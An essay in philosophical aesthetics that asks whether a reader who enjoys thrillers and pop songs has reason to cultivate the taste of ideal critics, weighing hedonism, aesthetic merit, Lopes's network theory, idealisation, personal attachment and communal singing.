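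This reply is strong for books, because Joan can close one she isn't enjoying. It is weaker for music, which other people often choose for her, and for food, as Nguyen found when he had to travel a long way for a meal he liked. It also assumes that enough good work is available. In the same essay, Hume says that someone who knows books and people well gets little enjoyment outside a small circle of select companions. He considers this an advantage because such a person's friendships are deeper. Joan might agree about friendship and still not want to lose interest in most of her neighbours or most of what is on the radio.

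### How well people know what they enjoy

So far we have taken Joan's word that familiar music gives her 6 units an hour. In *A New Problem for Aesthetics*, the painter Kevin Melchionne argues that people are poor judges of their own aesthetic experience, including how much they enjoyed something, what caused the enjoyment, and whether it has changed over time. He thinks philosophers have focused so much on disagreements between people that they have overlooked the confusion within each person. If he is right, Joan can't be sure that she knows what she likes.

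Part of his evidence concerns memory. In studies of pain and annoying noises, people's later judgements of an episode depended heavily on its most extreme moment and its end, and very little on the rest. If this holds for music, it could easily mislead a listener. Suppose a symphony's five movements give her 3, 3, 3, 9 and 9 units of enjoyment, and an album gives her a steady 6. If all the parts are equally long, she enjoys the album more on average, since the symphony's average is 5.4. But the symphony's best moment and its end are both 9, so she may well remember it as much better. Critics could make the same mistake when they tell Joan how rewarding demanding works are.

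Other studies concern choice, where people seem to mispredict what they will enjoy. Timothy Wilson and his colleagues let people pick an art poster to take home, and asked some of them to explain their preferences first. Those who explained were less likely to hang the poster later. In a similar study with jam, people who gave reasons changed their preferences more often and moved further from the opinions of experts. Apparently they settled on whatever reasons came to mind and then chose a poster or a jam to match.

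Melchionne admits that art is more complicated than jam, but he thinks this should make us trust our judgements even less. That is a reasonable guess, but he also accepts that simple reports of a present state, such as being bored, are much more reliable than theories about why. Joan surely knows that she was bored by the volume of Proust she tried, though she knows less well how much she enjoyed last month's thrillers or how much she would enjoy Proust next year.

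So Joan's contentment with her present taste is weaker evidence than it seems, and she can't dismiss the critics just by saying she already knows what she enjoys. But this doesn't show that the critics know better. If giving reasons disturbs people's preferences, critics, who give reasons for a living, may be affected more than most. Melchionne suspects that some people in the art world enjoy clever explanations of austere works more than the works themselves, without realising it. Learners also have a motive to misjudge their progress. In *Aesthetic Disappointment*, Quacchia (2020) suggests that people partly form their taste by adapting their preferences to cope with disappointment. After 100 hours of string quartets, Joan might talk herself into loving them because she has put in so much work. If she gave up, she might decide that nobody really enjoys them.

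Psychologists put more trust in a person's report of liking something if that person later buys or uses it, and Joan can apply the same test to herself. She could write down how much she is enjoying a record halfway through and at the end, then check after a few months which records she has played again when alone.

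## Whether good work gives people a reason to like it

Suppose Joan tests her records this way for a year and finds that she plays pop songs most often and enjoys them most. A friend might say she checked the wrong thing. Schubert's songs are better music, he says, so she ought to like them more, just as she ought to admire a brave rescue more than a clever advertisement, whichever entertains her more. If he is right, Levinson's question has an answer that doesn't depend on her enjoyment.

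### The normative question

Servaas van der Berg, in *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics* (2020), separates two questions about aesthetic value. The first is what makes a value aesthetic, so that the gracefulness of a dance counts as an aesthetic value and the kindness of the dancer doesn't. The second, which he calls the normative question, is what makes an aesthetic value a reason for anyone to do or feel anything. Joan's friend is relying on an answer to the normative question.

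Dominic McIver Lopes illustrates the normative question with a story in *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (2021). Arsineh sees a light bulb called the Plumen 001 at a design museum and judges it beautiful. She tells Fionn, who is in the next room on his way to the café, to go and see it. He grants that the bulb is beautiful, that he has excellent taste, and that if he looked at it he would feel the pleasure anyone should feel, but he asks, "So what?"

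Lopes argues that we can explain why Arsineh judges the bulb correctly without explaining why Fionn should go and judge it at all. He thinks a theory that can't explain why Fionn should go also can't explain why we should send children to music lessons or make the long hike to Machu Picchu. Joan is in a weaker position than Fionn, who at least knows that he would like the bulb.

### The hedonist's answer

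Aesthetic hedonists would tell Fionn that looking at the bulb will please him, and that everyone always has some reason to get pleasure. Lopes writes that if Fionn asks what is so great about pleasure, the hedonist has no further answer. Hedonists would likewise tell Joan that she has a reason to listen to Schubert if the experience would be a good one for her. If it wouldn't be, they can't give her another reason. So a hedonist can't agree with Joan's friend that she ought to like Schubert regardless of how much pleasure results.

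The friend could reply that hedonism gets reasons wrong. Van der Berg reports an argument about overvaluation from James Shelley, one of hedonism's most persistent critics. People sometimes fail to enjoy an excellent work, and hedonists can easily explain that this is bad because these people miss a pleasure. But people also sometimes adore a mediocre work, and here hedonism seems to give the wrong verdict. If pleasure is the only reason to engage with art, a reader who is thrilled by a feeble novel has done very well, and an ideal critic who finds it feeble is missing out. Hedonists usually add that a pleasure counts towards a work's value only if it rests on a correct understanding of the work. But if pleasure is what ultimately matters, it is unclear why they should add this condition.

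A hedonist can reply that the condition concerns how good the work is, not what anyone has reason to enjoy. Someone who loves a cheap wine because he thinks it is a fine one has a false belief about the wine. That belief may cause him trouble later, for example if he buys a case as a present for someone who knows wine, but there was nothing wrong with the pleasure. This reply is consistent, though it means giving up the idea that people who love mediocre work are making any mistake in loving it, which Joan would probably be happy to do.

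Another objection is more damaging to Levinson, who says that good art gives experiences worth having even when they aren't pleasant. Shelley (2019), in *The Default Theory of Aesthetic Value*, asks how this could explain the value of Picasso's *Guernica*, which people find shocking and disorienting. If a woman says she values exercise because she enjoys it, we may be surprised that she enjoys it, but her enjoyment explains why she values it. If she says she values *Guernica* because it disorients her, we still want to know what is good about being disoriented. She could answer that the painting is morally eloquent. But eloquence is a quality of the painting, not of her experience, so her explanation now relies on the painting being good in its own right.

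Kendall Walton, another philosopher of art, answers this by saying that aesthetic pleasure typically includes pleasure in admiring something, and we can take pleasure in admiring how well Picasso disturbs us. Shelley replies that people also take pleasure in admiring the first ascent of Everest, which doesn't make it an aesthetic achievement. The obvious way to pick out the aesthetic cases is as those where we admire something for its beauty, grace or the like, but then the beauty comes first and the pleasure is a response to it.

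This seems right about *Guernica*, so Levinson's explanation can't stop at "worth having". Simple hedonists, who appeal only to pleasantness, avoid the problem, but they have to say that *Guernica* either pleases people or isn't much good.

### Kant's demand for agreement

Kant thought that someone who calls something beautiful, such as a rose, reports a pleasure and also claims, in words that Lopes quotes, "not that everyone does so judge" but that everyone ought to. If I say only that I like oatmeal, I make no such claim, and you can dislike it without either of us being wrong.

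Kant's reason depends on the source of the pleasure. When we recognise a flower as a flower, imagination organises what we see, the understanding supplies the concept of a flower, and the process stops. When we find something beautiful, imagination and understanding keep stimulating each other without settling on a concept, and we enjoy this "free play". The pleasure doesn't depend on any need or project of our own, and everyone has both faculties, because nobody could experience the world without them. So if my pleasure really comes from free play, anyone else who attends properly should feel it too.

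If Kant is right, critics who call a Schubert song beautiful imply that Joan is missing something when it bores her. Fionn could accept this and still stay in the café. He agrees about how people should judge the bulb if they judge it, but he wants to know why he should judge it at all.

Lopes considers several answers on Kant's behalf. One is that people like to share their pleasures, so Fionn has a reason to enjoy what Arsineh enjoys. Kant knew this, but he treated it as merely a fact about human psychology, which couldn't support the kind of demand he had in mind. Another answer, from the Kant scholar Rachel Zuckert, is that free play helps us improve the concepts we use to make sense of nature, which everyone has a reason to do. Lopes himself proposes that judging beauty is a form of autonomy, which for Kant means following laws that we give ourselves. Our power of judgement sets its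 own principle, and a judgement of beauty depends on nothing else. If everyone always has a reason to judge autonomously, Fionn has a reason to go and look at the bulb.

Lopes takes that last premise from Kant without defending it. Even if we grant it, it doesn't single out this bulb. Fionn might find a beautiful teapot in the café, and Joan could exercise her imagination and understanding on a well-made pop song. The argument gives her a reason to find some things beautiful, but none to choose the critics' favourites.

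Kant recommends thinking for yourself, thinking from the position of everyone else, and thinking consistently. Following the Kant scholar Samantha Matherne, Lopes argues that philosophers who quote Kant on ignoring a hundred voices have paid too much attention to the first policy, which is meant to guard against prejudice. Joan would still break the second if she dismissed Schubert without ever trying to hear what his admirers hear, though she could probably satisfy it in a few evenings.

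### Works that merit liking

Joan's friend compared Schubert to a brave rescue. Gorodeisky (2019), in *On Liking Aesthetic Value*, develops this kind of comparison into a theory. People merit respect, and a tragic hero such as Oedipus merits pity, whether or not anyone feels it. She argues that a work with aesthetic value merits a certain kind of pleasure in the same way. It merits this pleasure because it is good, rather than being good because it pleases people, just as, for Aristotle, a generous act is worth enjoying because it is good.

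Gorodeisky doesn't claim to prove this, but she offers some evidence from how we talk about art. She recommends Elena Ferrante's Neapolitan novels to her friend Abigail, who spends two months reading them. Abigail agrees they are excellent but "must confess" that she didn't like them. Gorodeisky would be disappointed and think Abigail had missed the novels' beauty. If we recommended books only to pass on true beliefs about them, she argues, she would have no reason to be disappointed.

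But people are also disappointed when a friend doesn't enjoy their favourite beach, mostly because they hoped to enjoy it together. Gorodeisky's better evidence is that the sentence "*The Ambassadors* is a great novel but it merits no liking" sounds odd. This suggests that great novels deserve to be liked, but not that anyone who fails to like one has done something wrong.

She also borrows an example from the philosopher Susan Wolf to show that a work's value doesn't come from its benefits. If the Dutch painter Gerrit Dou had become a scientist instead, people would have enjoyed some other excellent painter of the period, and perhaps nobody's life would have been any worse. Yet Dou's paintings are still great. Hedonists can answer this fairly easily by saying that a painting's value is its power to please. A painting can have that power even if another would have pleased people as much,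 just as aspirin relieves headaches whether or not ibuprofen is available.

Joan would object more simply that Gorodeisky has so far told her only that this value merits her pleasure, not why she should care about it. Gorodeisky is officially neutral about where aesthetic value comes from, but she leans towards saying that it is basic. She thinks we can explain why *The Ambassadors* is good by pointing to its sentences and characters, but that asking in general why aesthetically good things are good makes as little sense as asking why a life of well-being is good.

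Shelley defends a similar idea by comparing beauty with pleasure. Suppose a friend says he treasures Bosch's *Last Judgment* for its beauty. We may be surprised that he finds it beautiful, but not that he values something he finds beautiful. Everyone's explanations of why they value things stop somewhere. Hedonists stop at pleasure, and Shelley sees no reason why we can't stop at beauty.

That is a fair point against hedonists, but it doesn't help Joan as much. In Shelley's example, the speaker already sees the beauty of the painting, and we expect people to value the beauty they see. Joan doesn't hear the beauty of the quartets and has only learned from critics that it is there, so a shrug is a much less convincing reply to her. She already wants pleasure, so hedonists don't have to persuade her to care about it.

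### Requirement or permission

There are also too many good works for anyone to know them all. If Joan reads forty books a year for fifty years, she will read 2,000. There are surely more good books than that, and there are also good music, paintings and gardens. If everyone were required to like every good work, Joan would fail to meet almost all of these requirements, and so would every critic who ever lived.

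Gorodeisky's solution is that merit is unconditional but defeasible. A good work merits everyone's pleasure, but other considerations can outweigh this. One of her examples is *The Tale of Genji*, a novel written at the Japanese court about a thousand years ago in a language that, according to historians, was unreadable within a century. It merits the pleasure even of people who will never learn that language, most of whom have excellent reasons not to. Another is the Velvet Underground's first album. It merits the pleasure even of someone whose parents played only classical music and who shrieks with pain at a note of late-1960s rock, though she may sensibly decide not to train her ear for it.

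In a footnote, Gorodeisky suggests that such practical considerations count against putting oneself in a position to enjoy the work, not against enjoying it. This distinction is useful, but it limits the reasons that merit can give Joan's friend. If the effort of learning Heian Japanese isn't a reason against enjoying *Genji*, then the merit of *Genji* may not be a reason for learning Heian Japanese either. Its merit determines which response would be right for someone who could already read the book. Fionn's question comes up again, since he could agree that the bulb merits his pleasure and still order a coffee.

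Abigail has read all four of Ferrante's novels and believes they are excellent, so she is already in a position to enjoy them, but she doesn't. Gorodeisky calls her lack of pleasure a failure of responsiveness and compares it to failing to respect a person who merits respect. But when we fail to respect someone, we wrong that person, and nobody can wrong a novel. Jokes may be a better comparison. A funny joke merits laughter, but someone who has had a long day and doesn't laugh hasn't failed in any duty, even if she can see why it is funny. She would be making a mistake only if she said it wasn't funny. On this model, liking a good work is appropriate but not required.

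Gorodeisky could reply that a person who never laughed at any good joke would be missing something important. That is true, and it may support a weak requirement to respond to some good things. Many moral philosophers think the duty to help others is like this, in that we must help some people but have a lot of freedom to choose whom and when. Joan would satisfy such a requirement by responding to well-made songs and thrillers, as long as some of them are good, and it would be snobbish to deny that some are.

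Perhaps the friend's complaint is about proportion rather than Schubert alone, and he thinks Joan likes her songs too much for what they are. Gorodeisky thinks that people can like an object more than it merits, and that someone who learns that an object doesn't merit her pleasure is under rational pressure to return to it and try to revise her feelings. This view would give us the claim we need to call a guilty pleasure a fault, which is that good works merit liking in proportion to their quality.

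This claim is demanding. Liking depends on mood, memory and how tired we are, most of which have nothing to do with how good a work is. Gorodeisky imagines one reader who enjoys *Pride and Prejudice* for its perceptiveness and another who enjoys it because Elizabeth Bennet reminds her of her daughter. Gorodeisky says the second reader is wrong. That seems harsh, because this reader is enjoying something other than the novel's merits, and she goes wrong only if she takes her enjoyment to show how good the novel is. Joan doesn't make that mistake, since she believes Schubert is the better composer. She likes her songs partly for real merits, such as a good tune, and partly because she danced to them when she was nineteen.

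So merit seems to make it permissible for Joan to like Schubert. It also seems to give her a reason not to call the quartets worthless, and perhaps some reason to respond to good work of some kind. Her friend wanted to show that she is required to prefer the quartets, which would take a further argument.

### Lopes's network theory

The views so far mostly consider people who look at, listen to or read artworks. In *Précis of Being for Beauty*, a summary of his 2018 book, Lopes thinks this leaves out most of what people do with aesthetic value. His examples include a talk show host who started a book club, a dance teacher, a man who restored his grandmother's garden, and someone who digs through the source code of video games. Each is an expert in a narrow area, and someone good at restoring gardens may be no good at restoring games. Ideal critics, by contrast, are supposed to respond well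 to everything.

Lopes starts from the idea that anyone who does anything has a reason to succeed at it by using her skill. He calls success through skill an achievement. A work's aesthetic value gives someone a reason to act when it helps make that act an achievement for her. For example, a photograph's striking composition may be a reason for a curator to hang it by the door, for an editor to print it uncropped, and for a visitor to stop and look at it.

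He then tries to show why such acts belong to social practices. Suppose you take photographs and also promote them. These tasks need different skills, so you would do better to concentrate on taking photographs and find a partner to promote them. This works only if you both have the same idea of what makes a photograph good, which Lopes calls an "aesthetic profile". You might both favour crisp modernist pictures rather than soft ones that imitate paintings. Once enough people coordinate around a profile, they have a practice, and each member's wish to succeed gives her a reason to follow its norms. Practices then divide as people specialise further. Lopes argues that this view, which he calls the network theory, predicts the specialisation we see among experts, whereas hedonism is at best consistent with most of it.

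On this view, Joan already has aesthetic reasons, because she is a practised reader of thrillers. If an author has cleverly hidden a clue in the second chapter, Joan has a reason to notice it, and noticing it is a small achievement. The suppleness of Proust's sentences is a reason for people who have the skill to appreciate them. Joan doesn't have that skill yet, and Lopes's theory doesn't seem to require her to acquire it.

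One objection is that this explains how to do well in a practice you have joined, but not why you should join that practice rather than another. Lopes partly answers this in the book by arguing that achievement within aesthetic practices gives people meaning and well-being, and that we have reasons to support practices we don't belong to. The first point is a reason to join some practice, which Joan has already done. The second might persuade her to vote for a subsidy for her local orchestra, but she could do that without ever attending a concert.

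Difficulty alone isn't a very good reason to take something up, so it isn't enough to argue that reading Proust is a greater achievement than reading thrillers because it is harder. Reading *Swann's Way* in a mirror is harder than reading it normally, but that isn't much of a reason to do it. If the practice of reading Proust offers better achievements than the practice of reading thrillers, this must have something to do with what Proust's readers get to appreciate, and we then need to explain why that is valuable. Of the four theories, the network theory is the most plausible description of where people's everyday aesthetic reasons come from, and it also requires the least of Joan.

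### Whether critics detect value or create it

We have mostly assumed that critics are right about Schubert without asking what makes them right. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask the same about critics. The tracking view holds that ideal critics would favour Schubert because his music is good, while the constitutive view holds that his music is good because ideal critics would favour it.

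Suppose a drug in the water makes every critic prefer McGonagall to Milton. On the tracking view, the critics have become unreliable and McGonagall is as bad as before. Defenders of the constitutive view can agree that he is still bad by saying that drugged critics are no longer ideal. But they then have to explain what makes a critic's condition ideal. They can't say that ideal critics are the ones who recognise what is good, because on their view what is good depends on which critics are ideal.

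Gorodeisky and Shelley are clearly on the tracking side. Hedonists disagree among themselves. Van der Berg describes an influential version of hedonism on which the joint verdict of true judges fixes the aesthetic facts, whereas Levinson, on Riggle's account, thinks that critics only indicate them. Lopes thinks that a work's own features make it vivid or graceful, while facts about us explain why we belong to a practice in which those features have that effect. This is a little like chess, where a position is checkmate because of where the pieces are, whatever anyone thinks, but it is up to people whether they play a game in which that arrangement is checkmate.

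### Enoch's challenge

The constitutive view needs a reason to prefer the responses of ideal critics to everyone else's. David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that theories of this kind don't have one. His targets were theories of well-being, morality and reasons for action in which an idealised person's responses make things good or right, but the argument carries over to taste. Sobel sets out the argument and then replies to it.

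Enoch gives the example of a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because there is a correct time and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. But if whatever your watch showed became the correct time, you would have no reason to charge the battery, since a slow watch would be right too. Similarly, if an idealised person's desires detect what is good for her, we can see why she needs full information. If her desires make things good for her, it is hard to see why her uninformed desires wouldn't do just as well.

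They plainly wouldn't do as well in practice. In Sobel's example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable. Enoch accepts that theories about informed desires get such cases right, but he thinks this isn't enough, because we could invent many theories that give the right answers, and we need some other reason to believe one of them. People who are unsure what to do often try to imagine their options more vividly, and Enoch thinks they do this because they believe there is something to find out. He allows one way to avoid this objection, which is to admit that we are proposing a revised notion of value rather than describing the one people already have.

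Sobel replies that the information has a different purpose, which is to ensure that a person's desire is for the thing itself. Someone with a false picture of a thing wants it as she imagines it, not as it really is. Full information lets her discover what the option would be like, as a careful tasting of ice cream does, but whether the option is good for her still depends on what she wants once she knows this. Sobel also doubts that anyone idealises just to get answers they already favour, because a common complaint against these theories is that nobody could know what their fully informed self would want, which would make the theories a poor way to get those answers.

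Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the challenge still stands. One difficulty for Sobel, raised by a referee, is that people who taste ice cream already want a flavour they will enjoy, so the information just helps them get it. It is a further step to let information change what someone wants for its own sake and then give the new desire authority over the old one. Sobel responds that Enoch can't rely on this distinction because he rejects a similar one elsewhere. This may be a good reply to Enoch, but it doesn't remove the difficulty.

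### How the challenge applies to Hume's critics

If Sobel is right, someone who holds the constitutive view could say that ideal critics respond to a work as it is, while other people respond to a work they have partly imagined. This fits quite well with delicacy, good sense, freedom from prejudice and the habit of rereading, since each helps a critic respond to what is actually in the work.

It fits comparison less well. Someone who has heard only crude ballads can know every note of one of them. If she then hears Schubert and stops enjoying the ballad, she may have learned nothing new about it, and her taste has simply changed. Some effects of long practice are similar. Requiring wide comparison makes sense on the tracking view, because it may make a critic better at detecting quality. But on the constitutive view, we need a reason to give her later taste more weight than her earlier taste.

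Sobel's argument also concerns a person's own desires. It supports giving authority to what Joan would want if she knew what her options were like, not to what other well-informed people want for her. Suppose Joan reads all of Proust and understands him as well as most critics do, but still prefers thrillers. Her preference now takes account of what Proust is like, so Sobel's reasoning would favour it, at least about what is good for her to read.

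Enoch's concession may be more useful to defenders of the constitutive view. They could say that we need a shared standard for some purposes, and that the joint verdict of careful and experienced people is the best one available. Hume's comparison with colour suits this proposal, because we can agree to judge a coat by daylight without supposing that candlelight shows a false colour. A prize committee or a national gallery has to choose somehow, and it would be foolish to let the least attentive people decide. This is a reason to let critics award the prize, but Joan can accept the result, and even think it fair, without having any reason to like the winner.

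## Personal attachment as a reason not to follow the critics

Joan may also lose something by adopting the critics' taste. Levinson urged people to develop that taste in 2002, but in *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste* (2010) he raised a worry about his own ideal. He found a tension between his belief that some artworks are demonstrably better than others and his belief that personal taste matters a great deal.

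In a passage that Riggle quotes, he says that a person's taste is part of what makes her who she is. He calls her aesthetic preferences, taken together, her "aesthetic personality". He describes ideal critics as preferring all and only what is best, so they all have the same preferences and, by this definition, the same aesthetic personality. The closer Joan came to being an ideal critic, the less her taste would distinguish her from the others.

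### How critics who agree might still differ

Levinson thinks that ideal critics can remain distinct individuals, and he gives three replies. In his 2013 paper, Riggle disputes all of them.

One reply is that critics who now agree have different pasts. Perhaps one grew up with brass bands and another with disco, and nothing can change that. Riggle objects that Levinson defines aesthetic personality as consisting only of preferences, so a person's history isn't part of it. Growing up with brass bands may have caused a critic's present taste, but it isn't one of her preferences. Even if the reply worked, it would be little comfort to Joan, who would keep only the memory of having loved her songs.

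Levinson also says that two critics with the same preferences will experience the same work differently, because each brings her own memories to it. Again, the definition mentions only preferences, not experiences. Riggle considers changing it but doubts that this would help, because a critic's experiences are her reasons for preferring one work to another. If two critics agree about works of every kind, their experiences are probably much alike too. They could still have very different experiences, as two people might agree about which things are red while seeing different colours. But then, he says, nobody would ever notice the difference, and much of the value of being distinctive lies in expressing it. This last step seems too quick, because two critics who both rank the same requiem first could publish completely different essays about it.

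The reply Levinson trusts most is that critics can choose freely among works they consider equally good, which could allow a lot of variety. Suppose the critics agree that a thousand works are equally great, and each critic has time to get to know fifty of them well. If two critics picked their fifty at random, they would have only two or three in common on average.

Riggle asks why such choices should count as part of anyone's personality. If one critic feels like looking at a Warhol today and another would rather see a Motherwell, though they agree about the merits of both painters, perhaps they only seem different. That is plausible for a passing mood. But if someone thinks Schubert and Brahms equally good and has always preferred Schubert, we probably learn more about her from that than from any opinion all critics share. So Levinson can probably preserve some variety among critics, but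 he can't preserve Joan's taste this way, because her thrillers aren't among the thousand works.

### Whether it matters to be different

Some philosophers think a world without differences of taste would be terrible. Nehamas (2000), in *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment*, wrote that nobody would want the whole world to like the same things, even if that were possible. In a later book he called this a nightmare and "a desolate, desperate world".

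Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, tests this claim by describing two such worlds. In one, everyone acts as if they love the same works but only some people do, which would obviously be bad. In the other, everyone really does love them. Riggle says that if he lived there, every room would be his style and every song would delight him, and he can't see what would be wrong with that.

Nehamas's own essay gives Riggle some support. Nehamas points out that two readers who agree that *The Magic Mountain* is a great novel still argue about what is great in it. People in the loving world would therefore still have plenty to discuss, but they might discover fewer good things. When tastes differ, people try different books and bands, and everyone else benefits when someone finds a good one. This is a reason to want variety in the world, but not a reason for Joan in particular to have unusual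 tastes.

Riggle also tests whether a unique taste matters by imagining two people who share a taste that nobody else has. Each is about to learn to appreciate either Schubert's or Brahms's piano sonatas, and one chooses Schubert. If being unique mattered, the other would now have a reason to choose Brahms, which seems a silly way to decide. Riggle adds that, for all he knows, every city in the world contains someone with nearly his own sensibility, and this doesn't bother him.

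He also argues that even if people have reasons to be unique, these may not be aesthetic reasons. Believing only truths might be the ideal for beliefs even if some false belief would make a person happier. Similarly, a practical reason to be distinctive wouldn't show that the ideal critic is the wrong aesthetic ideal. This distinction matters for defining the ideal, but Joan is deciding how to spend her evenings, and a practical reason would serve her as well as an aesthetic one.

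### Oliver and the works he loves

Riggle thinks there is a better reason to hesitate, and he explains it with a story. Oliver loves Proust, the rock band Radiohead and the Italian painter Giorgio Morandi, but is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. He meets Oscar, an ideal critic, who offers him access to all the aesthetic value in the world if Oliver perfects his sensibility. Oliver is tempted but uneasy, as he might be about moving far from his closest friends.

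Oliver is afraid that he will stop loving Radiohead and Proust, or love them in a different way. He isn't afraid of becoming like Oscar. Plenty of people may already love exactly what he loves, and this makes no difference to him.

Most changes of taste don't involve a loss of this kind. People love a band for one summer, or rediscover a shirt at the back of the wardrobe. Riggle therefore thinks Levinson's definition is too broad, since each of these would count as a change in someone's aesthetic personality. Riggle has long admired Shakespeare, but he wouldn't be much bothered if he woke up one day admiring him less. He would mind a great deal if this happened with Radiohead, Proust or Schubert. He thinks this is because the works we love often express what we care about outside art. For example, Radiohead's music has a frenetic, emotional energy, and someone who would like to live that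 way may feel that they are doing so a little when they listen to it.

Love can also make people less interested in looking elsewhere. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal that he didn't envy Italians their skies, because he had all the beauty he wished for around his home. In *Swann's Way*, the young narrator throws his arms around some hawthorns and promises in tears that he will always love them. Riggle argues that if the ideal is to appreciate everything, we have to treat such devotion as a distraction. (He admits in a footnote that the narrator soon breaks his promise and eventually gets to Italy.)

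This seems to be the best reason so far for Joan to be careful, but it applies only to works she loves. She leaves most of her thrillers on the train, and she couldn't name half the songs she cooks to. If she replaced these with something better, she would lose nothing dear to her, though the songs she danced to at nineteen may be dear to her. So she has a reason to protect a few works, but not to turn down Schubert.

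It also isn't clear how often a wider taste destroys an old love, and Riggle doesn't estimate it. Nehamas once believed that television was vulgar and boring. He later thought the police series *Homicide* a worthy competitor to Ian McEwan's novels, and he evidently didn't give up Proust for it. Riggle also thinks we should sometimes give up attachments that depend on not having noticed something, or on ideals that aren't worth having.

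### Whether an ideal critic could love anything

Oliver might feel better about losing these works if he knew he would love others after his training. But Riggle argues that an ideal critic may be unable to love anything in particular. To understand a work completely, he says, we have to understand what there is to love about it. The critic must therefore either love everything lovable or be able to imagine loving it.

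Riggle can't conceive of a person who loves Proust, Hemingway, ball gowns, hip hop, Japanese pop and death metal, each for what makes it lovable. A critic who loves everything lovable in one genre is easier to imagine, but would lack the wide access to aesthetic value that made the ideal attractive.

It is also hard to imagine loving everything, because what we already love limits what we can imagine loving. Riggle asks us to picture Audrey Hepburn loving death metal, or Sid Vicious of the Sex Pistols loving bubblegum pop. A referee for his paper pointed out that the guitarist Marty Friedman left the heavy metal band Megadeth to pursue his love of Japanese pop. Riggle replies that Friedman lost interest in metal, learned Japanese and moved to Japan. Friedman's case shows that someone can love two very different kinds of music at different times, but not at once.

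The celebrities are weak evidence, since we know little about what either played at home, and many people own records of both kinds. Riggle needs only the more modest claim that nobody can love everything, which is surely true, if only because loving something takes time.

Riggle thinks the most promising reply is that a critic can judge a work without loving it or imagining loving it. The critic could set his own favourites aside when he assesses something else, as a fair-minded person sets aside her friendships when she decides a moral question. Riggle has doubts about the comparison. We can make sense of someone who understands right and wrong without any personal attachments, but he suspects that we find value in art through the particular people we are, so a critic who sets his attachments aside loses something essential to appreciation.

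He may lose something, but people do this quite well. A film reviewer who dislikes horror can often tell that a new horror film is good, and Riggle himself accepts that we sometimes know a friend would love a work that doesn't move us. Such judgments fall short of complete appreciation, but they are often enough for ranking works.

However, if this reply succeeds, it weakens Levinson's ideal in another way. If critics agree about merit but love different works, they share only a judgement, and Joan already accepts that judgement because she believes Proust is the better writer. She could become an ideal critic, see for herself why he is better, and still love a thriller more. But Levinson wanted her to share the critics' preferences as well as their opinions.

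Riggle ends by tentatively suggesting that the ideal is to have style. He means that a person's choices in music, clothes and so on should express what she cares about, and that she should look for new things among those she could come to love. Nehamas had made a similar suggestion. He judges his choices by whether they fit together and have made him an individual.

This would let Joan start from her own taste, but it would give her little guidance about Proust, because she would have to know whether she could love him. Kieran doubts that people can reliably predict how a better-trained version of themselves would respond. Having choices that fit together isn't always good either, since a snob's choices may fit together perfectly.

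### Singing in a square

Riggle and Nehamas are both concerned with what happens to the individual. Cross (2024), in *Social Aesthetic Goods and Aesthetic Alienation*, thinks this focus leaves out much of what people value in art, namely making and enjoying it together.

Cross's main example is Sacred Harp singing, a kind of group singing that began in eighteenth-century New England and takes its name from an 1844 hymnal. The singers divide into four vocal groups and face each other around a hollow square, with no audience. They take turns standing in the middle to choose a song and beat time. Participants talk about the power of the harmonies and the sense of creating something that none of them could create alone. They are keeping alive songs that earlier generations handed down, and they can expect others to go on singing after they have gone. Cross says that people value merging into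 a group in this way for its own sake, and also value the chance to stand out.

Cross argues that it conflicts with aesthetic hedonism of Levinson's kind. On his reading, the hedonist ideally pursues the richest pleasures available, taking ideal critics both as models and as what Levinson called "truffle pigs", who find the best pleasures for the rest of us. Someone who went to a singing in this spirit would see the other singers as a means to her own enjoyment. Cross compares her to a person who spends time with people only for his own pleasure and therefore never has a real friend.

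Cross discusses several ways for a hedonist to respond. One is to form a group dedicated to finding the richest pleasures, whose members also enjoy sharing them. He calls this a "hedonistic posse" and says most artistic communities are nothing like it. Another is to point out that some pleasures are social in themselves. Cross finds this version of hedonism more attractive, but he thinks people value singing together itself, not only the pleasure it gives them.

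A hedonist could also say that feeling cut off from a community is sometimes a good sign. Cross imagines a woman who reluctantly eats her community's traditional green Jell-O salad. She may be right that there are better things to eat and that she should go and find them. Cross accepts that exploring is valuable and that pleasure can guide it. He concludes that pleasure is one of several sources of aesthetic reasons, and that community and tradition are probably among the others. We can make new commitments, as we can make new friends, but only so many at a time.

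Cross's argument counts against a motive, not a trained ear. A woman with all five of Hume's traits could sing in the square as wholeheartedly as anyone, provided she wasn't preoccupied with her own enjoyment. For Joan, it matters more whether training would make her worse company. If two years of Schubert left her wincing whenever her friends sang along to the car radio, her private enjoyment of the quartets might not make up for the loss. Otherwise, Cross gives her no reason to avoid Schubert, and she might find the same kind of fellowship in an amateur choir that sings his music.

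### Following critics who resemble you

Joan could let critics find things for her without trying to acquire their taste, just as people use truffle pigs without trying to become like them. But she would need critics who look for the kind of thing she likes.

Hume leaves room for personal attachment. "We choose our favourite author as we do our friend," he writes in a passage that Riggle quotes, because we feel a special sympathy with writers whose temperament is like our own. One reader is inclined to mirth and another to reflection. Hume blames nobody for such differences of temperament, or for those of age, so his true judges could have different favourites. Levinson's worry about identical critics therefore seems to come more from Levinson's ideal than from Hume's essay. But temperament doesn't excuse every preference, since Hume still thinks it absurd to put Ogilby level with Milton.

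Ross (2008), in *Humean Critics*, argues that Hume's critics must be real people, because practice and comparison require experience built up over time. She adds imaginative fluency and emotional responsiveness to Hume's list of traits. Like Levinson, she thinks these critics can guide the rest of us to rewarding experiences, as she says in a 2020 interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*. But a reader gains more from following some real critics than others. In *Two Thumbs Up*, Ross therefore encourages people to find and follow critics whose taste they share, and she thinks ordinary consumer-advice reviews serve this purpose best.

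A reader can benefit a lot from following a critic who shares her taste. Suppose Joan would like 300 of the 1,000 novels in a shop, and her newspaper's reviewer agrees with her on 80 percent of the novels she would like and 80 percent of those she wouldn't. The reviewer will praise 240 of the 300 she would like and 140 of the other 700. If Joan picks one of these 380 novels, she has a 63 percent chance of liking it, compared with 30 percent if she picks at random. A more distinguished critic may be a much better judge of literature but agree with her on only 55 percent of each group. He will praise 165 of the novels she would like and 315 of the others, so following him raises her chance to just 34 percent, which makes him almost useless to her as a guide.

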